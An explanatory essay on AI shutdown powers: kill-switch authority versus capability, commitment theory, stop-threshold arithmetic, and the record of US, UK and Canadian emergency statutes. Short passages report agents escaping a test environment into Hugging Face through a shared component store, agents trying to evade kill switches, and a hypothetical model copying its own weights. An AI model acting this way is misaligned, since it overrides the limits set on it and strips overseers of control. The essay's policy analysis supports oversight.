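# Pre-committed emergency powers and shutdown authorities for AI developers and governments

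## What are pre-committed emergency powers, and why settle them in advance?

A pre-committed emergency power is permission to take an exceptional step, granted before it is needed. States have long had such powers. The Roman republic let its emergencies lapse automatically after six months, and in 1795 France became the first modern nation state to write emergency provisions into its constitution. Applying such powers to AI is more recent. An AI developer may promise to halt training at a stated level of danger, or a parliament may pass a law that lets a minister order a running system shut down. In both cases, people decide before a crisis what they will do, or let others do, during it.

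A *standing emergency power* is an authority, granted in advance and unused in normal times, that lets a named person or body take an exceptional step when a stated condition holds. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* describes powers that the U.S. Congress has delegated "on a standby basis," which the President can use only after formally declaring a national emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the President declares an emergency, and 13 more that become available when Congress declares one. Other countries often put such powers in their constitutions, and *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of constitutions have emergency provisions.

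Improvised measures don't count as pre-committed powers. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls against two models from the AI company Anthropic, though nobody had used such controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

### What there is to stop

An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. Its behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer finds the weights through a *training run*, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called *inference*. Halting a training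 run usually doesn't interrupt service to customers, but halting inference may quickly cut off a service for millions of people.

Many customers use a model through *hosted access*, which means they send requests over the internet to machines that the company controls. The weights stay on those machines, so the company can withdraw the model from everyone at once. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, it can't withdraw those copies, because anyone with a copy can run it on other hardware.

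An *agent* is an AI system that can plan and carry out a complex task with little human involvement. According to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, agents differ from ordinary chatbots in having direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services, so they take actions that a chatbot would only describe. This complicates stopping an agent, because switching off the model behind it does not recall messages it has already sent, and instructions it has already issued may still go through.

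A *frontier developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. *Loss of control* means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot promptly stop it. A developer who notices misbehaviour and ends it within a minute has had a malfunction, perhaps a serious one, but has kept control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, as long as the systems remain inside data centres. An emergency is harder to handle if a system has begun to spread and gather resources elsewhere.

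### Capability, authority, duty and promise

The phrase "kill switch" covers four different things, and a person or institution can have any one of them without the rest.

The *shutdown capability* is the technical means to stop or restrict a system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one example, Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and it then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The company claims that the shutdown works even against an agent trying to evade it. A firm that buys the product still has to decide who may use it, and on what grounds.

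*Authority* is the legal right to order a stop. Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, state agencies may require a company to suspend a system temporarily after a serious incident. The agencies do not need to own any servers to have this right, but an order works only if the company is able to comply. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, treats authority and the means of stopping a system separately. One subsection covers the means that large developers must maintain, and another covers the orders that the Secretary of Homeland Security may give.

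A *duty* removes the choice of whether to act. In legal drafting the difference is often a single verb, with *may* giving an official authority to order a stop and *must* imposing a duty to do so. Under the European Union's AI Act, a national authority must restrict, prohibit or recall a system if formal defects, such as a missing safety marking, persist. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also suspend its own use once it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Perez points to a weakness in this second duty, which is that the organisation that has to stop also judges when it must.

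A *promise* is a commitment that a company makes voluntarily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the framework's Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders usually cannot force a company to keep such a promise, and the company can rewrite the text.

An emergency stop that anyone may use can still go unused if it depends on a bystander choosing to act. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. By Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though there was a marked stop button nearby that anyone was free to press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

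Perez has tried to measure which element is missing when harm from AI continues. He had two language models from different laboratories classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, a stop was available but went unused. In the other 632, no stop was available, though one was possible. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology.

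The headline ratio depends on a coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and he concedes that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such material would move many of them to the technical side. For agentic systems, the ratio reverses even under this rule, with 30 of 35 cases lacking the technical means. The sample is small, the classification is the one Perez trusts least, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents (most of the others involved vehicles and robots). Still, if the pattern holds, a law that only grants authority would help least with the systems that are hardest to stop.

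### The six parts of a stop power

Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that every emergency constitution has to answer six questions, if only implicitly: what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors whether the government acts legally, who exercises the powers, and what the powers are. A stop power over AI raises almost the same questions, which fall into six parts.

The *trigger* is the condition that must hold before someone may, or must, use the power. Drafters can make it narrow and easy to check, or as loose as "general danger", which about a quarter of emergency constitutions listed as a ground in 2017. The *holder* is the person or body that decides. Some constitutions split this role between a legislature that declares the emergency and an executive that then acts. The *permitted measures* are what the holder may do, and constitutions define them in terms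 ranging from "all powers necessary" to long, detailed lists. For an AI service, drafters can write a *graduated response* that starts with slowing the service, then moves to disabling one capability, suspending the system, and finally shutting it down.

*Duration* is how long the measure lasts. An *expiry clause* ends it after a fixed time unless someone renews it. *Review* checks whether the holder used the power lawfully, and its form and timing vary. In the French tradition of the state of siege, the legislature can watch the executive during the emergency, while in the British tradition of martial law, the ordinary courts judge the executive afterwards. If a company's main product has been shut down, winning a ruling a year later may help it very little.

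The last part, the *restart condition*, has no close counterpart on Bjørnskov and Voigt's list. When a state of emergency ends, the ordinary law applies again without anyone having to repair it, but a stopped AI system stays off until somebody turns it on, and somebody has to decide what evidence would justify restarting it. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found that none fully specified when operation may resume.

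The table shows all six parts for two fictional cases: a rule at an AI company and an order under a country's law.

| Part | Company rule (invented) | Government order (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In a test before release, a model copies its own weights to an outside machine | A hosted model is disrupting hospitals, power or water, and its operator has failed to stop it within an hour |
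| Holder | The head of safety, who must act | The technology minister, who may act on written advice from the cybersecurity agency |
| Permitted measures | Pause the training run and cut staff access to the model | Slow the service, disable the model's tools, suspend it or shut it down, using the mildest step that ends the disruption |
| Duration | No fixed end | Seven days; parliament may renew the order once |
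| Review | The board hears the case within three days, and an outside evaluator reads the logs | A court hears the company's appeal within five days; the order stands meanwhile |
| Restart condition | The evaluator repeats the test twice and the model does not copy itself | The agency confirms that the company has fixed the fault, or the order lapses |

The imaginary company's rule gives its head of safety a duty to act, but to outsiders it is only a promise, since the board could repeal it. The minister has the authority to act but no duty to do so, and could lawfully do nothing while the hospitals struggle. The two texts also differ on what happens if the problem remains unsolved. The company's model might stay paused for years if no evaluator is ever satisfied. The government's order could lapse with the fault still in place, and the company would then be free to switch the model back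 on.

### The arguments for and against deciding in advance

One reason to settle these matters early is speed. The Brennan Center says emergency powers are meant to strengthen the executive temporarily in crises that move too fast for Congress. This reflects a common belief that only the executive has the information, decisiveness and speed to respond, which *The Bound Executive* (2021) questions using evidence from the pandemic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* raises the further worry that governments may not take the danger of AI seriously until an emergency has arrived. That would be a poor time to start building the means of shutdown. Deciding early also settles who is responsible. Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown of an AI service, and Perez doubts that a power spread so widely could work in a real emergency.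 Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the American bill, told reporters that the government needs "clear authority and process", according to Anadolu Agency. A legislature can design that process better when it is calm, and can insist on an expiry clause, a standard of evidence and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to do roughly this, with "meaningful standards and a defined process", if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off.

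One objection to settling emergency powers in advance is that drafters can only provide for what they imagine. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not alter. Perez's earlier list of six places where someone might halt an agentic system did not include that channel, and none of the laws he surveyed covers it. Having a power ready also tempts governments to use it. Katz and McCubbins argue in *Constitutions of Exception* that clauses for suspending a constitution threaten democratic stability. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to obtain border wall money that Congress had expressly refused him. US emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, but the Brennan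 Center describes the renewals as routine. Finally, passing a shutdown law can give people false assurance. The German broadcaster DW, reporting on the American bill, noted concerns that models may at some point become able to bypass a kill switch, and that even an enacted law would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

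## How does a rarely used power change the behaviour of those who hold it and those subject to it?

A shutdown power may affect what people do even if it goes unused for years. A developer has more reason to fix faults early if it expects a minister to use the power than if it expects the minister to hesitate. The power also affects the minister, because people can ask why he or she didn't use it to stop a system. Its effect depends largely on whether people believe the holder would act, a problem that economists and political theorists have worked on since the 1950s.

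### Why anyone would bind themselves

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained commitment with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so a simple refusal to go higher doesn't convince him. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up a choice, which illustrates Schelling's claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

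The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A company's promise to halt training is weaker still, since the company can release itself. Only its reputation then holds it to the promise, though Schelling considers reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. Reputation can work this way only if outsiders know what the company promised and what it then did. The promise also has to be clearly worded, because negotiators who want to retreat look for a new reading of their earlier position. Schelling gives "productivity" as an example of a term vague enough to allow one. A trigger such as "serious danger" would leave a company plenty of room to reinterpret its promise.

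Someone who makes a sincere promise may still have good reason to break it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows why with the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, so the government might announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best thing the government can do. People foresee this and build there anyway, and the government then builds the levees. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

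Governments make a mistake when they treat people's past decisions as fixed, because people made those decisions partly by predicting what the government would do next. Kydland and Prescott prove that choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only if expectations about later policy don't affect people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome. This holds even when policymakers are neither stupid nor short-sighted.

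A promise to halt at a danger threshold has the same structure. The company benefits at once, because regulators, staff and customers trust it more. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already had much of that benefit and must choose between an expensive halt and carrying on. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker departs from them, and that are slow to change "in all but emergency situations." That exception is awkward for a stop power, which matters only in emergencies.

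Writers on constitutions often compare such rules to the story of Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza, who thought that kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to enforce the law even against the king. But Elster had come to doubt the comparison. The book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

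Seip's remark is a useful test for proposals about AI. A legislature that passes a shutdown law mostly binds developers and future ministers. If a company asks for such a law, it is worth checking whether the law would burden the company's rivals more than the company itself. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional claim that people precommit when they are calm to prevent rash decisions later. A parliament that writes its shutdown law in the weeks after a frightening incident is doing something closer to the reverse, since it may be alarmed when it makes rules for calmer times.

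### The sanction that stays unused

Shutting down a widely used AI service would hurt the public as well as the developer, so a minister who threatens it would usually prefer not to go through with it. Schelling studied threats of this kind and concluded: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." If a developer is sure that the minister would act, it repairs the fault and no shutdown is needed. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a power has gone unused because everyone took it seriously or because they knew no minister would use it.

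The size of a threat matters mainly because it affects whether people believe it. Schelling's example is prison for overtime parking, which would deter drivers unless they found the threat too extreme to believe. A regulator whose only power is to shut down a service has this problem with minor violations. A developer that files a report late can safely ignore the threat, because nobody would shut down a service with millions of users for that.

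Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed an *enforcement pyramid*. A regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to suspending and finally revoking its licence, and it comes back down when the company complies. One chapter is called "The Benign Big Gun", after a regulator that holds severe sanctions and rarely needs them. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argues that regulators can speak softly if they carry big sticks, but that a hierarchy of lesser sanctions is crucial. In this theory, the severe sanction affects negotiations lower in the pyramid, where a company agrees to a modest repair because it can see each step that would follow a refusal. American food regulators, for example, can order a recall but nearly always obtain a voluntary one.

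John Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* page lists research supporting the theory, including a 2016 systematic review on deterring corporate crime and a study of how companies comply with disclosure rules. But Braithwaite helped to invent the theory and chose the list himself. Regulators also enforce disclosure rules repeatedly, so companies learn from experience how regulators respond, whereas developers could learn little from a power that a minister uses once in ten years. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) warns that violence as the final sanction can be counterproductive, in which case making the top of the pyramid tougher no longer pushes regulation down towards persuasion. Switching off a model is not violence, but it might backfire in a similar way if developers began to hide faults for fear of it.

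### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose there are signs that a system is about to cause a disaster, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Stopping the system costs *C*, whether or not the danger was real. The disaster would cost *L*, and stopping prevents a share *e* of that loss. If nobody stops the system, the expected loss is *pL*. If somebody does, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Stopping is the better choice when

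*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

As an illustration, if a stop costs $0.5 billion, the disaster would cost $50 billion and stopping prevents 80 percent of the damage, the threshold for stopping is a 1.25 percent chance of disaster (0.5 / (0.8 × 50)), or one in eighty. An official who stopped systems at this level of danger would be following the right policy, even though about seventy-nine out of eighty stops would be unnecessary.

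The threshold depends heavily on circumstances. If copies of the model are already running elsewhere and a stop would prevent only 10 percent of the damage, the threshold rises to 10 percent. If a stop would cost $5 billion because hospitals and businesses depend on the service, it rises to 12.5 percent. Schelling describes a related tactic in which an agency deliberately spends its annual budget early to force the legislature to give it more. A developer whose customers cannot do without its model has made a stop harder to order, even if it didn't intend to.

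The same arithmetic shows the value of a graduated response. If slowing the service costs only $0.05 billion and prevents 40 percent of the damage, it is worth doing once the danger exceeds 0.25 percent. A full shutdown is then the better choice only above 2.25 percent, because slowing the service would already have prevented part of the damage. An official with both options would therefore act sooner and shut systems down less often. The official would also have more bargaining power, because a developer facing a 1 percent danger could doubt the threat of an official who can only order a shutdown, but would believe a threat to slow the service.

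The formula leaves out time. Waiting can be worthwhile if better evidence will arrive within the hour, but if the system is spreading, each delay reduces the share of damage that a stop would still prevent. Using the formula also requires an estimate of *p*, and people in an emergency may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

### Why the person in charge waits

The person who decides rarely bears the losses in the formula. Suppose an executive would lose 20 units of something she values, such as pay or reputation, if she ordered a stop that looked like a false alarm, and 40 if she failed to prevent a disaster. Her own threshold is 20 / (0.8 × 40), or 62.5 percent, fifty times the level that would be best for society.

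This calculation assumes that she loses the 20 units for every stop, including the justified ones, because a disaster that never happened leaves little evidence that she was right. If investigators could always establish afterwards whether the danger had been real, she would lose them only for false alarms, and her threshold would fall to about 38 percent. Keeping good records would therefore make her somewhat more willing to act, though still far too slow to do so.

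A *safe harbour* protects someone from liability or dismissal if they use a power in good faith and turn out to be wrong. If it cut the executive's loss from a false alarm from 20 units to 2, she would act once she put the chance of a real emergency at 6.25 percent. That is a large improvement, but still five times the best threshold for society. To match that threshold, her loss would have to fall to 0.4 units. Removing it entirely would go too far, since she would then have no personal reason to avoid halting a service on the slightest suspicion. The good-faith condition helps to prevent this, because she loses the protection if she acts carelessly or to hurt a rival. A legal safe harbour also can't prevent some losses, such as colleagues' anger or a missed promotion.

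Accountability also changes what an executive risks by failing to prevent a disaster. If she has the power to stop a system, she can no longer plead that nothing could be done, and investigators can ask when she learned of the danger and why she waited. Directors' legal duties may make waiting riskier still. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two parties to an accident may lose the ability to prevent it at different times. A developer that reports a danger to a minister with shutdown powers gives the minister such a chance, and with it some of the responsibility. The minister may therefore prefer never to receive the report. This is a good reason to pair a stop power with a duty to report, and to record who received each warning.

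Sharing a power among several people can also diffuse blame. Suppose two executives can each stop the system alone. Whoever stops it bears all 20 units of blame for a false alarm, but if neither acts, they split the blame for the disaster and bear 20 units each. Each executive's threshold is now 20 / (0.8 × 20), or 125 percent, so neither will act even when the danger is certain, as long as each ignores the chance that the other might. The safe harbour lowers the threshold to 12.5 percent. If the two had to decide together and shared both kinds of blame equally, their threshold would be 62.5 percent, the same as for one executive alone. The worst arrangement is therefore one where a single person answers for stopping and nobody in particular answers for failing to stop. The riders who walked past the escalator button near Boston were in roughly this position. Requiring a second signature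 can still be worthwhile to guard against misuse, provided both people must record a decision whether or not they choose to stop the system.

### Moral hazard and its limits

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone or something else is expected to limit the damage. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build on a flood plain because they expect levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a promise of no bailouts may not be credible, because bailing out flood victims is desirable once the water has receded and the public knows this from past behaviour. Similarly, a developer might release a riskier model because the government could always switch it off, and legislators might neglect testing rules because they have already passed a shutdown law.

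The comparison is limited because a levee protects the homeowner for free, while a shutdown takes away the developer's revenue. A developer that expects to lose revenue in its own emergency has a reason to avoid one, unless the government compensates it or the shutdown costs it very little.

Moral hazard would also have to increase the risk a lot to cancel the benefit of a power to stop development. If a stop reliably prevents 80 percent of the damage, the chance of a disaster would have to rise more than fivefold to leave the public worse off, ignoring any losses the stops themselves cause. If it prevents half of the damage, the chance would only have to more than double. These figures assume that the holder would use the power in time. An executive who waits for a 62.5 percent chance of disaster would let many smaller risks through, and developers might have taken those risks because they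 trusted her to act. Moral hazard is most harmful when people rely on a power that its holder is unlikely to use.

### What voters reward

An elected official has a further reason to neglect a stop power. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters or only for cleaning up after them. The study covers more than 3,000 counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares federal spending on relief and on preparedness in each county in the three years before an election with the vote for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so neither a county's usual politics nor a popular president could explain the result.

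Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect, and even the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval was only about 15 percent of the effect of relief. Government spending followed a similar pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

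Healy and Malhotra also estimated the benefits that voters were ignoring. An extra dollar spent on preparedness reduced disaster damage by about $7.37 within a single election cycle, and by about $15 in total when they counted later years. Both figures are uncertain, and the standard error of the first implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra caution that further projects would probably achieve less than the average, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

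Their explanation for the pattern is incomplete. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and the size and timing of preparedness projects made no difference. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. The executive faces the same problem after a successful stop. A later study in *Political Behavior*, which Route Fifty reported in *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), traced opposition to such spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Better-informed voters might therefore reward preparation.

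These results also do not prove that politicians will always neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra note that the United States invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of September 2001, perhaps too heavily, because the danger was vivid and the checks were easy to see. A government might rush to create AI shutdown powers after a similar shock and then neglect the staff and drills that keep them usable. After Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when asked a slightly different question, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern.

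## What does the record of national emergency powers show?

Governments have declared enough emergencies for researchers to study how holders of a rarely used power behave. Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and that half of the world's governments declared one in 2020 during the pandemic. A state of emergency usually lets the executive skip ordinary procedures and suspend some rights. Researchers have mainly studied whether these powers help governments handle disasters and whether they damage democracy.

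### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions on an index from 0 to 1. One part covers how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on how many people or bodies must declare it, how many must approve it and how many grounds the constitution lists. The other covers the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament, censoring the media or seizing property. The average score for emergency powers rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

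*Emergencies* tests these constitutions using natural disasters, since no government chooses when an earthquake strikes. It uses up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. The paper estimates how many people a disaster would kill, given how many it affected and the country's population, income and type of government. If emergency powers work as intended, countries with stronger powers should lose fewer people in disasters of similar size.

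Countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers had more deaths. The coefficient on those powers was 0.807, with deaths on a logarithmic scale, so a constitution at the top of the powers index went with roughly 2.2 times as many deaths as one at the bottom. The standard error implies a range from about 1.25 to 4 times. A more typical difference of 0.1 between two countries went with about 8 percent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern, and the overall difficulty of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths.

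Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters for other purposes. Where the executive had more emergency powers, larger disasters were followed by more regulation and higher public spending. They interpret their estimates as causal, partly because countries that suffer more disasters don't have noticeably stronger emergency powers. This makes it unlikely that countries adopted strong powers because they had frequent disasters. But the study mostly compares different countries, not the same country before and after a constitutional change, so a weak civil service or badly enforced building codes could still explain why sweeping powers and high death tolls occur together.

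Bjørnskov and Voigt also found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which makes explanations of this kind harder to dismiss. If the powers themselves caused deaths, the extra deaths should be concentrated where governments used them. Their estimate of this comparison is imprecise, so it doesn't settle the matter. The study gives good reason to doubt that broad powers save lives, but weaker reason to believe that they cause deaths.

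A country is not necessarily better off without emergency rules. Voigt reports that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions are significantly more likely to declare an emergency than otherwise similar countries that have them. Among countries with such provisions, governments declare more emergencies where the rules make it easier. Voigt argues that politicians and citizens tend to overreact to rare catastrophes, and that written limits agreed beforehand can protect them from doing so.

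### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the research, described in their Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the data and method. That version used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, and accounted for differences in economic development and inequality. Both figures are relative, so a 75 percent increase would raise a 2 percent yearly risk of erosion to 3.5 percent.

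Governments don't declare emergencies at random, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of emergency powers on democracy. An insurgency or attempted coup may damage democracy whatever powers the government uses, and a leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people and jail more than 40,000. His government had been tightening its control over the courts and the media before the coup, so Turkish democracy might have declined anyway, though probably more slowly.

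Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were. This suggests that declaring an emergency is not enough by itself to harm democracy. Political conflict may do much of the damage, or it may give leaders more opportunity to use emergency powers against their opponents. Peltz's results can't fully separate these explanations. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks harm democracy mainly by speeding the growth of a repressive state and corroding politics, more than through emergency powers themselves.

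Case studies can show how leaders use emergency powers, but not how often that use is harmful. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* covers Hungary, India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela, which were chosen because their democracies had eroded. Hungary has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then Covid and then the war in Ukraine. Its government often used its emergency powers for matters unrelated to the crisis, and repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency rules to widen its own powers.

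### Three statutes compared

The laws of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada put different obstacles in the way of a government that wants emergency powers.

| | United States: National Emergencies Act (1976) | United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (2004) | Canada: Emergencies Act (1988), public order emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for an emergency | The Act has no definition | Serious threatened damage, urgent need and a gap in existing law | A threat to national security that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively |
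| Time limit | One year, which the President can renew | Regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones | 30 days, which the cabinet can extend with Parliament's approval |
| Role of the legislature | Can end the emergency, subject to the President's veto | Must approve the regulations within seven days | Must confirm the declaration, and either house can revoke it |
| Inquiry afterwards | None required | None required | Compulsory |

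### The United States: renewal without a vote

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after a Senate inquiry found that the country had been under declared emergencies continuously since 1933. The Act didn't define an emergency, so the President could declare one at his discretion, but Congress could end it by a *concurrent resolution*, which takes a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the President for signature.

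That check lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court struck down this kind of "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a man whose deportation the House of Representatives had ordered by its own vote. The Court held that Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the Act to require a *joint resolution*, which the President can veto. Ending an emergency against the President's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

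In February 2019, a majority of the House voted to end the emergency over the border wall, and 59 of 100 senators did the same in March. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency. But President Trump vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override him, and the emergency continued.

Renewal takes much less effort. In the 90 days before an emergency's anniversary, the President publishes a notice and sends it to Congress, and no vote follows. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored this duty for most of the Act's history. An expiry clause therefore does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can also renew them.

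Many of these emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict trade and financial dealings in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents used it mostly for sanctions until 2025, when Trump became the first to read it as authorising tariffs, which he imposed on imports from almost every trading partner. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished a power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports Chief Justice Roberts's point that the words on which the government based its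 case, "regulate" and "importation", are sixteen words apart in the statute and "cannot bear such weight."

The Court's ruling limits what a president can do under one emergency statute, but it doesn't make emergencies harder to declare or easier for Congress to end. It also came late, about ten months after the broadest tariffs were announced. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs, but those rulings were on hold during the appeal, so the government kept collecting them.

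### The United Kingdom: the law that ministers avoided

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the UK government make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, but under much stricter conditions. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be urgently needed, proportionate and compatible with human rights, and ministers must have reason to think that existing law would be too slow or not effective enough. The regulations also can't ban strikes, impose military service or change criminal procedure, according to the Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation*.

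Ministers didn't use the Act during Covid, although the pandemic looked like the kind of catastrophe Parliament had written it for. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2020) noted in April 2020 that governments had used the Act's predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act of 1920, twelve times but had never used the 2004 Act. There is no sign that ministers have used Part 2 since. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, which prepares for a review in 2027, still describes it as a last resort.

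Ministers relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 for the lockdowns in England. A separate new law, the Coronavirus Act, made changes to public services that might have to stay in place for some time, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*. Professor King told a UK parliamentary committee that emergency regulations would have suited some of these changes poorly. The new Act suspended local elections and provided the legal basis for the furlough scheme, which paid wages for 11 million jobs. It would have been hard to keep renewing such measures every month.

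This explains the Coronavirus Act better than it explains the lockdowns, which ministers imposed by regulation anyway. The 1984 Act was an obstacle to using the 2004 Act, because ministers could hardly claim that existing law was inadequate while using it to close most of the country. The 2004 Act's ban on changing criminal procedure may have mattered too, since the Coronavirus Act allowed more court hearings by video, but the Law Gazette notes that nobody raised this obstacle in the parliamentary debates.

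The choice of law weakened Parliament's control. Under the 2004 Act, both houses would have had to approve the first lockdown regulations within seven days. Under the 1984 Act, the House of Commons didn't vote on them until May 4, more than five weeks after they took effect. A parliamentary committee later found that most of the new Covid laws were secondary legislation, which ministers often made without Parliament's prior approval, and that ministers' use of urgent procedures was not always justified. Moosavian, a lecturer in law at the University of Leeds, argues that ministers made the least use of the code best designed for the purpose.

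### Canada: nine days of powers and four years of review

Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had abused. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, temporary and critical situation that seriously endangers Canadians, exceeds what a province can handle and can't be dealt with effectively under any other federal law. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe national security is threatened.

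No government used Canada's Emergencies Act for 34 years. Then, in January and February 2022, protesters against Covid restrictions filled downtown Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks and blocked several border crossings. On February 14, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Act, which allowed it to ban some assemblies and order banks to freeze protesters' accounts. The government revoked the emergency nine days later.

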